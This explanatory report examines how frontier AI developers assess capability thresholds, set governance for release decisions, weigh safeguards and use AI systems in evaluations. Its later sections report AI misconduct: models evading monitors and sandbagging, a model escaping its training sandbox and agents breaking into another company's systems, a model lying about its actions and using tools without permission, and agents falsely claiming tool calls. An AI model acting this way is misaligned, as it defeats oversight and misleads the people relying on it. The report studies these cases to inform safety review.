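Each answer should come with a statement of the respondent's access to the model, including the version and scaffold they used. METR asked Anthropic to describe what access participants had and for how long. The version matters because Anthropic noted that some of its respondents' experience was with versions earlier than the final one. Assessors who want the views of both heavy and ordinary users can survey both and report the groups separately, which also allows comparisons with earlier models.

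If assessors follow up with anyone, they should ask everyone the same questions, or at least ask a random selection from both sides. With 16 respondents, this would take perhaps a day. They should keep the original answers next to the revised ones, with each person's reason for the change, so that an outside reviewer can see how much of the result came from the follow-up.

Finally, they should record dissent instead of trying to resolve it. Suppose eight experts put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%. With Anthropic's options, seven would have answered "unlikely" and one "likely". The median is 7.5%, below the 9.1% cutoff for the release decision in the earlier example, and the mean is about 17%, above it. Assessors should choose which to use before they have the answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they prefer.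 The mean is better if they have no idea which expert is right, because it treats each as equally likely to be. But if the two highest answers came from the only people who had used the model with its best scaffold, those answers deserve more weight than either the median or the mean gives them.

These steps make opinions easier to interpret but don't make the experts any better calibrated. To test calibration, assessors could also ask for predictions that they can check within days. For example, they might ask each respondent how likely the model is to complete each of five tasks from the team's backlog without help, then have the model try them. If someone gave each task a 10% chance and the model completed four, their view that it can't replace a researcher should count for less.

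### Measuring the speed of progress

Later in February, Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. The new test was whether AI could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities advance, not doubling its researchers' productivity. It called the change a minor edit, but the median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey had already reported doubled productivity, so under the rejected reading Anthropic might have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

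When researchers work faster, progress speeds up by less, because they also have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of staff work and five weeks of computation. If AI makes the staff twice as fast, the project takes seven and a half weeks, so it moves only a third faster.

The new criterion also deals with METR's point that AI could cause dangerous acceleration before it fully automates research, but it creates a different difficulty because a company must determine how much of any acceleration is due to AI. A company whose models start improving twice as fast may also have bought more computing power, hired more people or found a better training method. To isolate AI's contribution, it would have to know how fast its models would have improved without AI's help, and it has no comparable company working without AI to measure itself against.

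This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the model had improved more than expected from the earlier trend, but attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It added that early claims of large gains from AI had not held up. The faster trend may have continued. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is on the line Mythos set on Anthropic's index of overall capability, above the older long-term trend.

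Under the current policy, the threshold is met if the rate of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause, or if Anthropic's models could replace its research staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that neither condition had been met. The company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and the model was far from being able to replace research staff.

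The word "attributable" matters because, if progress had doubled and automation was one of several plausible causes, the policy would count the threshold as met, but Anthropic could still truthfully say that it had not attributed a doubling to AI. A reviewer should therefore ask first for the overall rate of progress, and then for the argument that rules out AI as a plausible cause of any increase. The word "sustained" also means the evidence will arrive late, since a company needs months of results to distinguish a lasting change from one unusually good model. METR had recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently algorithms use computation and how much a developer spends on different research inputs.

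The finding that a model is far from replacing research staff still depends heavily on what those staff think. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main reason was that its employees had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. By July, Mowshowitz was complaining that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was going on "vibes". General impressions from daily use are much harder to review than the February survey, which had a fixed question and a count of the answers that let METR find its faults.

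METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before release to examine whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR ran five tasks during ten business days of access, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic describes the outside testing as consistent with its own conclusion. The testing is useful support, but METR states that it did not design the work to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

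## Turning findings into a deployment recommendation

Whether to release a model depends on more than whether it exceeds a capability threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Later the same month, it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the model's conduct rather than its abilities.

Whoever makes the recommendation also has to consider how well the safeguards work, the model's benefits, what people can already do with other models, and the effects of a delay. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. The skill that lets Astra attack software also lets a security team find and repair flaws in its own software, so holding the model back leaves that team exposed for longer. Delay also hurts the developer. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that raising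 the security of its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a delay gives people time to run another test or repair a safeguard.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

At OpenAI, the process starts with a Capabilities Report, which contains the automated test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders from across the company, who can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways harm could occur, matches each one to safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different terms. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive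 as possible while still reducing the risk.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and can decide without the group, so the group can't block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee's oversight covers all of OpenAI, including the business.

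In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the advisory group and the committee "may" review and oversee its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage, so an outsider would need to ask whether the two bodies did so at any particular stage.

Anthropic organizes its process around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months instead of with each model. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the designated officer mentioned earlier, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They send the decision, the report and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. When Anthropic releases a model between reports, its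 policy requires a new risk analysis only if the company judges the model significantly more capable than those covered in its published analyses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Staff who write the two reports | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report |
| Recommends or comments | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
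| Can stop a decision | The board, by reversing it | The board and the Trust, when their approval is required |
| Can object without stopping it | The advisory group and employees | Employees and outside reviewers |

At both companies, the people who know the evidence best cannot veto a release, but they can make their advice harder to ignore by putting it in writing before the executives decide. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of it. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. Anthropic must also commission a public outside review if a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the published report leaves out important information. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

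Google says it sets an alert threshold for a capability so that it can start preparing before a model reaches what it calls a critical capability level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattack. Google thought that a revision within a few months might reach the critical level, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began preparing a response plan. An early warning like this gives a company time to build safeguards before it has to decide about release. But it is unclear from the quoted statements who at Google approves the response plan and who could reject it.

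### The options between release and refusal

A developer can restrict who uses a model. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's program for trusted security users, and that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI planned to widen access through another program, Daybreak Blue, once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and would help defenders while limiting misuse. OpenAI set no numerical threshold for this condition, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has met it.

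Everyone else received Astra with reduced functions. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around such refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds separate software that looks for misuse, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. Reviewers need to know how often an attacker gets past all these protections together, which they can't work out from the refusal rate.

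Neither restriction does much if the danger is the model's own conduct, because the model may do something harmful while carrying out an innocent task for a trustworthy customer. To address this danger, OpenAI added automated monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's copy uses tools, and that can stop the task. In August the company estimated that monitoring in its research systems added about 20% to the cost of the computation being monitored.

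Monitoring works better against a careless model than against one that hides what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model can avoid detection when testers tell it to underperform, and sometimes when they tell it to carry out sabotage. Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning. OpenAI notes that these results mostly come from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, a recommendation that relies on monitoring should explain why the model would not try to evade it.

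A developer can also keep a model for internal use only, as OpenAI did with Astra in August while it investigated the model's abilities. Internal use can still be dangerous. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. Because of such risks, Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover some unreleased models, including any that it uses for large-scale autonomous research.

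Delay is most useful when someone has stated what has to change before work resumes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, when it had new safety and security requirements in place. Astra came out a few weeks late.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

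The case shows that safety concerns can lead a company to shelve a finished model, but this decision was easier than some. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A company gives up less by shelving a flawed product than by shelving one that customers want and that is dangerous only because a few people would misuse it.

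### Safety cases before training continues

The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, before any decision about release. Then, on September 20, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. After incidents like these, a developer needs an argument that it is safe to continue training, as well as to release the model.

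On September 29, OpenAI set out how it hopes to make that argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes practices for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its performance. A safety case built on these practices would offer three kinds of support for the claim that the next stretch of training will not cause severe harm.

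1. **The model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.** Developers check the training tasks, some of them by hand, and penalize models that cheat. They also measure how often the model recognizes a test, and set a level at which they will not proceed.
2. **If it does attempt something, it cannot get out.** Developers have versions of the model attack the sandbox, the isolated system in which it trains, and they close the gaps it finds.
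3. **If it gets out, people will stop it in time.** A live monitor alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. Developers store the records where no agent can alter them.

Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家 reported that the company has since built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A model can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, so the time allowed for checking an alert matters more than the time needed to stop the model, unless the system pauses the run automatically.

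The layers of such a case protect much better if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is disposed to do harm despite passing its alignment tests, a 10% chance that the sandbox has a hole the model can find, and a 10% chance that the monitor misses what the model does. If these are independent, the chance that all three layers fail is 1 in 1,000. But a model that hides its intentions well enough to pass the tests may also hide them from the monitor. If such a model always evaded the monitor, the chance would be 1 in 100. The findings about Astra's ability to evade monitors make this a real concern, and someone reviewing the case should look for evidence about shared weaknesses before accepting the separate figures.

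OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter in one respect, since it requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described what safeguards at that level have to do in its September 1 announcement designating Astra Critical, where it also concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company set the standard first or wrote it to fit the safeguards it already had.

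### A worked example

Once the assessors have estimated the probability *p* that the model is above the threshold, they can compare the expected loss from each option. Suppose that releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards would remove 90% of that harm but add a loss of 20 units, in spending and in hindrance to legitimate users. Holding the model back would lose 60 units in revenue and benefits to the public. The expected losses are then 1,000*p* for release without safeguards, 20 + 100*p* for release with them, and 60 for holding back.

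| Chance that the model is above the threshold | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **10** | 21 | 60 |
| 5.3% | 53 | **25.3** | 60 |
| 14.3% | 143 | **34.3** | 60 |
| 50% | 500 | 70 | **60** |

Release with safeguards is best for any probability between about 2.2% and 40%. The two middle rows use the probabilities that remained after a negative result from the better and the weaker test in the earlier example. Assessors who disagreed about the quality of the test could therefore still agree on the recommendation, and would not need to settle their disagreement before making it.

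Now suppose a second decision-maker accepts all of these facts, including how many people an attack would probably kill, but gives each death ten times as much weight relative to the costs of safeguards and delay. The harm becomes 10,000, and the expected loss from release with safeguards becomes 20 + 1,000*p*. Holding back is now best for any probability above 4%. At 5.3%, the expected loss is 73 for release with safeguards and 60 for holding back, so the recommendation reverses although no evidence has changed. The two decision-makers could not use further capability tests to determine which of them had weighed the deaths correctly.

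More evidence could still help the second decision-maker choose. If the safeguards removed 93% of the harm instead of 90%, the loss from release with safeguards would be 57.1, again slightly better than holding back. Attacking the safeguards to test them may then be the most useful work, since a three-percentage-point difference in their effectiveness would change the recommendation.

A short delay for another capability test might also be worthwhile. Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. It has an 86% chance of also giving a negative result, which would lower the probability from 5.3% to 1.2% and make release with safeguards the best option, at a cost of about 32. If the result is positive, the probability rises to 31% and holding back remains best. The expected cost with the second test is about 36, compared with 60 without it, so the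 second decision-maker should accept a delay for the test if it costs less than 24. For the first decision-maker, the same test would be worth less than 8.

These calculations don't show who bears each loss. The developer bears much of the 60 if it holds the model back, while people outside the company bear most of the 1,000 if it releases a dangerous model. An executive who counted only the company's own losses would nearly always find that release was better. For this reason, Newman and colleagues object to companies alone deciding what is "safe enough". They note that food and drug manufacturers do not have the final say on the safety of their own products, and they want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds for AI. Outsiders could do this without running any tests, by deciding how much weight to give the harm.

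To make the choice of values visible, the assessors should give decision-makers not only a recommendation but also the options they compared, the probability they used and its range, the evidence for how well the safeguards work, and the point at which a different option would become best. In the example, they might recommend release with safeguards but add that anyone who puts the harm above about 7,500 should hold the model back. At that figure, 10% of the harm multiplied by 5.3% is roughly 40, which is the difference between the costs of holding back and of safeguards. An executive who disagrees then has to say whether they dispute the evidence or the weight given to the harm.

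### Whether competitors' conduct may count

The example leaves out other developers. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic can argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out any benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

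Such an argument can easily change a recommendation. Suppose a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, and 70% of the harm would happen through that model even if the developer did not release its own. The developer's release would then add only 300 of the 1,000 units of harm. At a probability of 5.3%, release without safeguards adds an expected 15.9 units of harm, compared with a loss of 21.6 for release with safeguards, so the developer appears to have no reason to use them.

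But the rival can make the same calculation. Each company counts 300 of the 1,000 units, so neither takes responsibility for the remaining 400. If neither uses safeguards, the expected harm is 53. If both did, the total cost would be 45.3, with 40 for the safeguards and 5.3 in remaining harm. A company acting alone would spend 20 to prevent 14.3 units of harm, but each would have good reason to use safeguards if it knew the other would too.

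Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem of this kind, and some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own work if necessary. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to implement.

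Defenders of the policy also argue that it is more honest than the alternatives. Williams and Freund consider what Anthropic could have done if it had kept its old commitment to pause and then found it could not build adequate safeguards. It could have paused and, in its own view, fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. Or it could have used the old policy's escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

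That incentive remains, however, because a marginal risk analysis depends on the same comparison. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information about its competitors to know which situation it is in, and a company in doubt can easily assume that its rivals are careless. Anthropic has also widened the conditions under which it can take competitors into account. Williams and Freund note that the first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They argue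 that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should push harder for regulation.

OpenAI's framework allows competitors' actions to affect its safeguards under narrower conditions. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Because the other model must already have been released, OpenAI cannot use a competitor's future plans to justify the change. Safeguards could still weaken gradually if each developer in turn settled for being slightly safer than the least careful one.

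Events in 2026 weaken the claim that a developer cannot realistically stop alone. OpenAI paused twice, for two weeks and then for 11 days. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any safety incident. But safeguards against the most capable attackers could take years to build, far longer than any of these pauses.

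OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as an argument for common standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the company's November proposal that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor their models. This would address the problem in the two-company example, where each developer needs to know what the other will do. The proposal requires a measure of capability that works across companies. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has left open how anyone would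 enforce the limits.

Competitors' conduct can justify more caution as well as less. Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a clear lead, but only if its model counts as highly capable and the company has no strong argument that the risk is contained. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly ahead and proposed that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless someone caught up. Anthropic's policy would not have required a delay, because the company had found Opus 5.5 to be below the threshold for a highly capable model.

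A developer that ignored its competitors could make the world less safe, so it is legitimate to consider them when deciding whether to release a model. They should not affect the finding about the model or the estimate of how much harm would follow from its release. Anthropic's written policy separates these questions by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. Assessors elsewhere can do the same by making two recommendations, first as if no other developer existed and then with competitors included. If the two differ, the executives are relying on their beliefs about other companies, and the board should ask what evidence supports those beliefs.

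## What AI systems already do in assessments and what that leaves to people

People sign the recommendation at the end of an assessment, but AI systems now do much of the work that leads up to it. They take part at four levels. If a person does the work with a model's help, the model *assists*. If the model produces a complete version that a person checks before anyone uses it, it *drafts*. If its verdict stands unless a person overturns it, it *decides subject to review*. If people act on its output without redoing the work, it *decides*, which is full delegation.

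Most of the examples in the table come from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Others come from commercial testing. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) describes his own company's software, which tests AI agents for finance, healthcare and programming.

| Step | What AI systems do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test items | Make up the messages in a test conversation, starting from a situation that people describe | Decides, within that situation |
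| Improving prompts and scaffolds | Find and fix faults in the testing software | Drafts |
| Running tests | Carry on a conversation of 50 turns with the agent under test | Decides |
| Grading | Score the finished conversations and link each score to evidence | Decides subject to review |
| Scanning transcripts | Flag suspicious transcripts for a researcher | Decides subject to review for those it flags; decides for the rest |
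| Drafting reports | Compile the findings and the evidence for them | Drafts |
| Comparing results with the threshold | Help to analyze the results | Assists |

### Writing and running the tests

Anthropic tests its models' conduct partly through automated audits, in which one model converses with another and looks for misbehavior. In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic has made public, a person describes a situation to investigate. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any tools the situation requires, and changes its approach as the conversation develops. A judge model scores the transcript. Nobody approves each of the auditor's messages, so the auditor decides what to test within the situation it was given.

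One of Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.6 shows what such audits leave to people. Researchers tested how much the model's good behavior depended on recognizing a test. They recorded its internal activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and used the difference to suppress the activity that represented being tested. When they reran the audits, misaligned behavior rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with misuse and harmful instructions. Suppressing unrelated activity had much less effect.

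The auditing software could measure this rise, but Anthropic gave two interpretations of it. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or noticing that a request looks like a test may just be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would be equally cautious with real users. Thousands more audits of the same kind would measure the rise more precisely but would not show which interpretation is right.

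### Repairing the tests

Anthropic's staff were short of time when they assessed Opus 4.6, and they used the model extensively to debug the testing software, analyze the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure its abilities. It judged the risk not significant because models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

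The second reason is partly circular if any of that evidence came from tests the model had helped repair. Evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's testing software, such as the staff's experience of the model in ordinary work or the tests AISI and Apollo Research ran, should count for more.

A model with no bad intentions could also spoil a test. If one step of a task keeps crashing, the model might repair the task by skipping that step, and the score would change for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An engineer who approves a change without understanding it has let the model decide, even if the model's official role is only to draft changes for inspection. A reviewer could ask for a list of the model's changes to the scoring code, and for a sample of tasks that the team ran before and after those changes.

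The same engineering skill could help with elicitation, because a model can write a new scaffold, run the tasks, read the failures and try again thousands of times. The user the assessors are trying to match may also be able to run such a search, so assessors who skip it could underestimate what that user would achieve. But automated search makes it even more important to take the final score from tasks the search hasn't used, because luck inflates the best score from 4,000 prompts more than the best score from forty. People would still have to choose which user the search imitates and decide when to stop it.

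### Reading the transcripts

Anthropic also used a model to check whether Opus 4.6 had deliberately held back on tests for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a version without safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, and for any sign that the tested model had considered them. It also gave each transcript a general score for anything strange or worrying. The researchers split up transcripts that were too long and had the grader score each piece separately.

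A researcher then reviewed the grader's response for each transcript it had given a sandbagging score above zero or a general score of at least 3 out of 10. The procedure did not send the other transcripts to a person, so the grader's verdict on them was final. Anthropic reported no instances of explicit sandbagging.

If a grader finds no sandbagging in 1,000 random transcripts, the true rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, assuming the grader would have caught every case. If it would have caught only half, the limit is about 0.6%. If it couldn't recognize subtle cases, the check sets no limit on how common they are. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could sandbag subtly, without stating its intention, and escape a check like this, but thinks current models are unlikely to do so consistently without sometimes revealing what they are doing.

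For this reason Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model had become worse during training. A numerical rule picked out tasks where a fairly poor result from an earlier version (the 30th percentile) beat a fairly good result from a later one (the 70th). Eight of about 200 tasks met the rule, and Anthropic's staff could explain six. Two were almost saturated and easy to cheat on, three involved refusals by versions with safety training, and one reflected a quirk in how the model handled short contexts. The other two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had no clear explanation for the drop. After what it called a "cursory investigation", it attributed the drop to harmless variation and said it would keep watching for similar cases. A program can apply the rule, but deciding that the two unexplained drops were not a concern was a judgment call.

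Anthropic leaves much more to AI systems when it monitors its own agents at work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one transcript in one to two million. This is monitoring, not capability assessment, but a company that cites its monitoring in a safety case is relying on AI systems' judgment of every transcript they cleared.

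### A self-rating of research automation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of that share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

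Anthropic used its own models to rate its AI research and development work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. The models rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 depends on words like "most" and "close", so small differences in how a rater reads them can change the published figure. Suppose 20% of the work was really at AL4 and 70% at AL3, and the models wrongly rated a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4. The measured AL4 share would then be 27%, close to the published figure.

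The same error would not easily explain the rise since February. If half of the work had been at AL3 then, wrongly moving a tenth of that half up would have produced a figure of at least 5%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. So the increase is probably real, if the raters and their instructions stayed the same. Business Today notes that Anthropic recognizes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company thinks other developers could reproduce the index and third parties could validate it. A simple check would be for outsiders to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

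METR, an outside group, has already assessed how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews. The main result, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people and much less by working autonomously. If they are right, the work at AL3 may have contributed more to the acceleration so far than the widely reported 26% at AL4.

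In September, Anthropic had found that its progress did not meet the doubling criterion in its threshold for automated research, but these figures reopen that question. METR's interval includes 2, so the estimate alone doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. The estimate also depends on which models the analysts count. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but says her colleagues did the investigation, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

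Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. A more accurate automation index would not have resolved these disagreements, because they are about what the evidence means for the threshold.

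### Two ways to divide the work

One proposal is to have AI systems measure against explicit criteria and leave interpretation to people. For instance, an AI system would check whether an agent used a forbidden website, and a person would decide what that implies about the agent's ability. The proposal works best when somebody can verify the measurement. Bousetouane distinguishes between findings that a program can confirm from the record of a run and scores that reflect a judge model's opinion. Some of the agents in his tests claimed to have saved information without ever calling the tool that saves it. Anyone can confirm from the record that such a claim is false, whichever model ran the test, but cannot confirm in the same way that an answer deserved 7 out of 10 for caution.

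Under this proposal, much of the judgment shifts to the people who write the criteria. In Anthropic's sandbagging check, somebody had to decide that a general score of 3 out of 10 should bring in a researcher and a score of 2 should not. Software could apply any of METR's three rules for counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but somebody would still have to choose among them. When a criterion is vague, the grader also makes judgments that nobody meant to leave to it, such as how little help counts as "low helpfulness."

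Bousetouane proposes that experts encode their judgment before testing begins, so that software can reuse it. The experts supply background on the field, situations designed to provoke failures, and the perspectives from which judge models should score. They also write scoring guidelines, rules about which actions the agent must take, and instructions for handling runs that go wrong. Bousetouane contrasts this with having a person take part in every decision, which is slow, and with having a person watch an automated process and step in when necessary. Earlier research on automation found that people who only watch lose track of the situation and intervene less well.

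He tried the method in 47 configurations, each with ten runs of 50 turns, for a total of 23,500 turns. The tests found agents that skipped mandatory compliance checks and others that made false claims about their tools. Bousetouane concludes that smaller, cheaper models can test agents built on frontier models if experts have prepared the material well. That is encouraging for a company that wants to find faults in a product, but to rule out a dangerous capability, assessors need to know how many failures or abilities the tests missed, and a list of the ones they found can't show that. The agents also did ordinary commercial work, so the study doesn't show whether experts could encode what they know about, say, judging a plan for a biological weapon.

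Encoding a judgment as a rule is a deliberate choice to make it earlier, with much the same advantages as setting a threshold score before testing. But unlike one person's misreading of a transcript, a mistake in an encoded rule affects every assessment that uses it.

Experts also can't write rules for everything a new model might do. Under a rule that required only a working attack, GPT-6 Astra's use of a remembered flaw would have counted as a success, and OpenAI needed people to notice the problem. So under this proposal too, people would still have to make some judgments after the tests have run, and probably more when a model does something new.

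### The hours that remain

Suppose an assessment takes 100 hours of human work, 20 of them spent on judgment, and AI systems take over the other 80 completely. Each assessment then needs only 20 hours from people, so the same staff can complete five times as many. Making the automated part faster wouldn't raise that number, because it already takes none of their time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, covers the general case. If a fraction *s* of the work takes as long as before and the rest becomes *k* times faster, output rises by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). With *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, that factor is about 3.6. It can't exceed 1/*s*, or 5, however large *k* becomes.

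Automation can therefore increase the total amount of human work. If assessments take so little staff time that the company runs ten times as many, its staff will need 200 hours for judgment alone, twice the 100 hours they originally spent on everything. The company might well want ten times as many assessments if it tests several versions of each model during training as well as before release. The result depends heavily on how much of the work is judgment.

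| Hours of judgment per 100 | Largest gain in output per person | Human hours if assessments rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 times | 50 |
| 10 | 10 times | 100 |
| 20 | 5 times | 200 |
| 50 | 2 times | 500 |

The figures in the table include no time for checking automated work. If people spend 10 hours per assessment reviewing the AI systems' work, on top of the 20 hours of judgment, the largest gain falls from 5 to 3.3 and the tenfold increase requires 300 hours.

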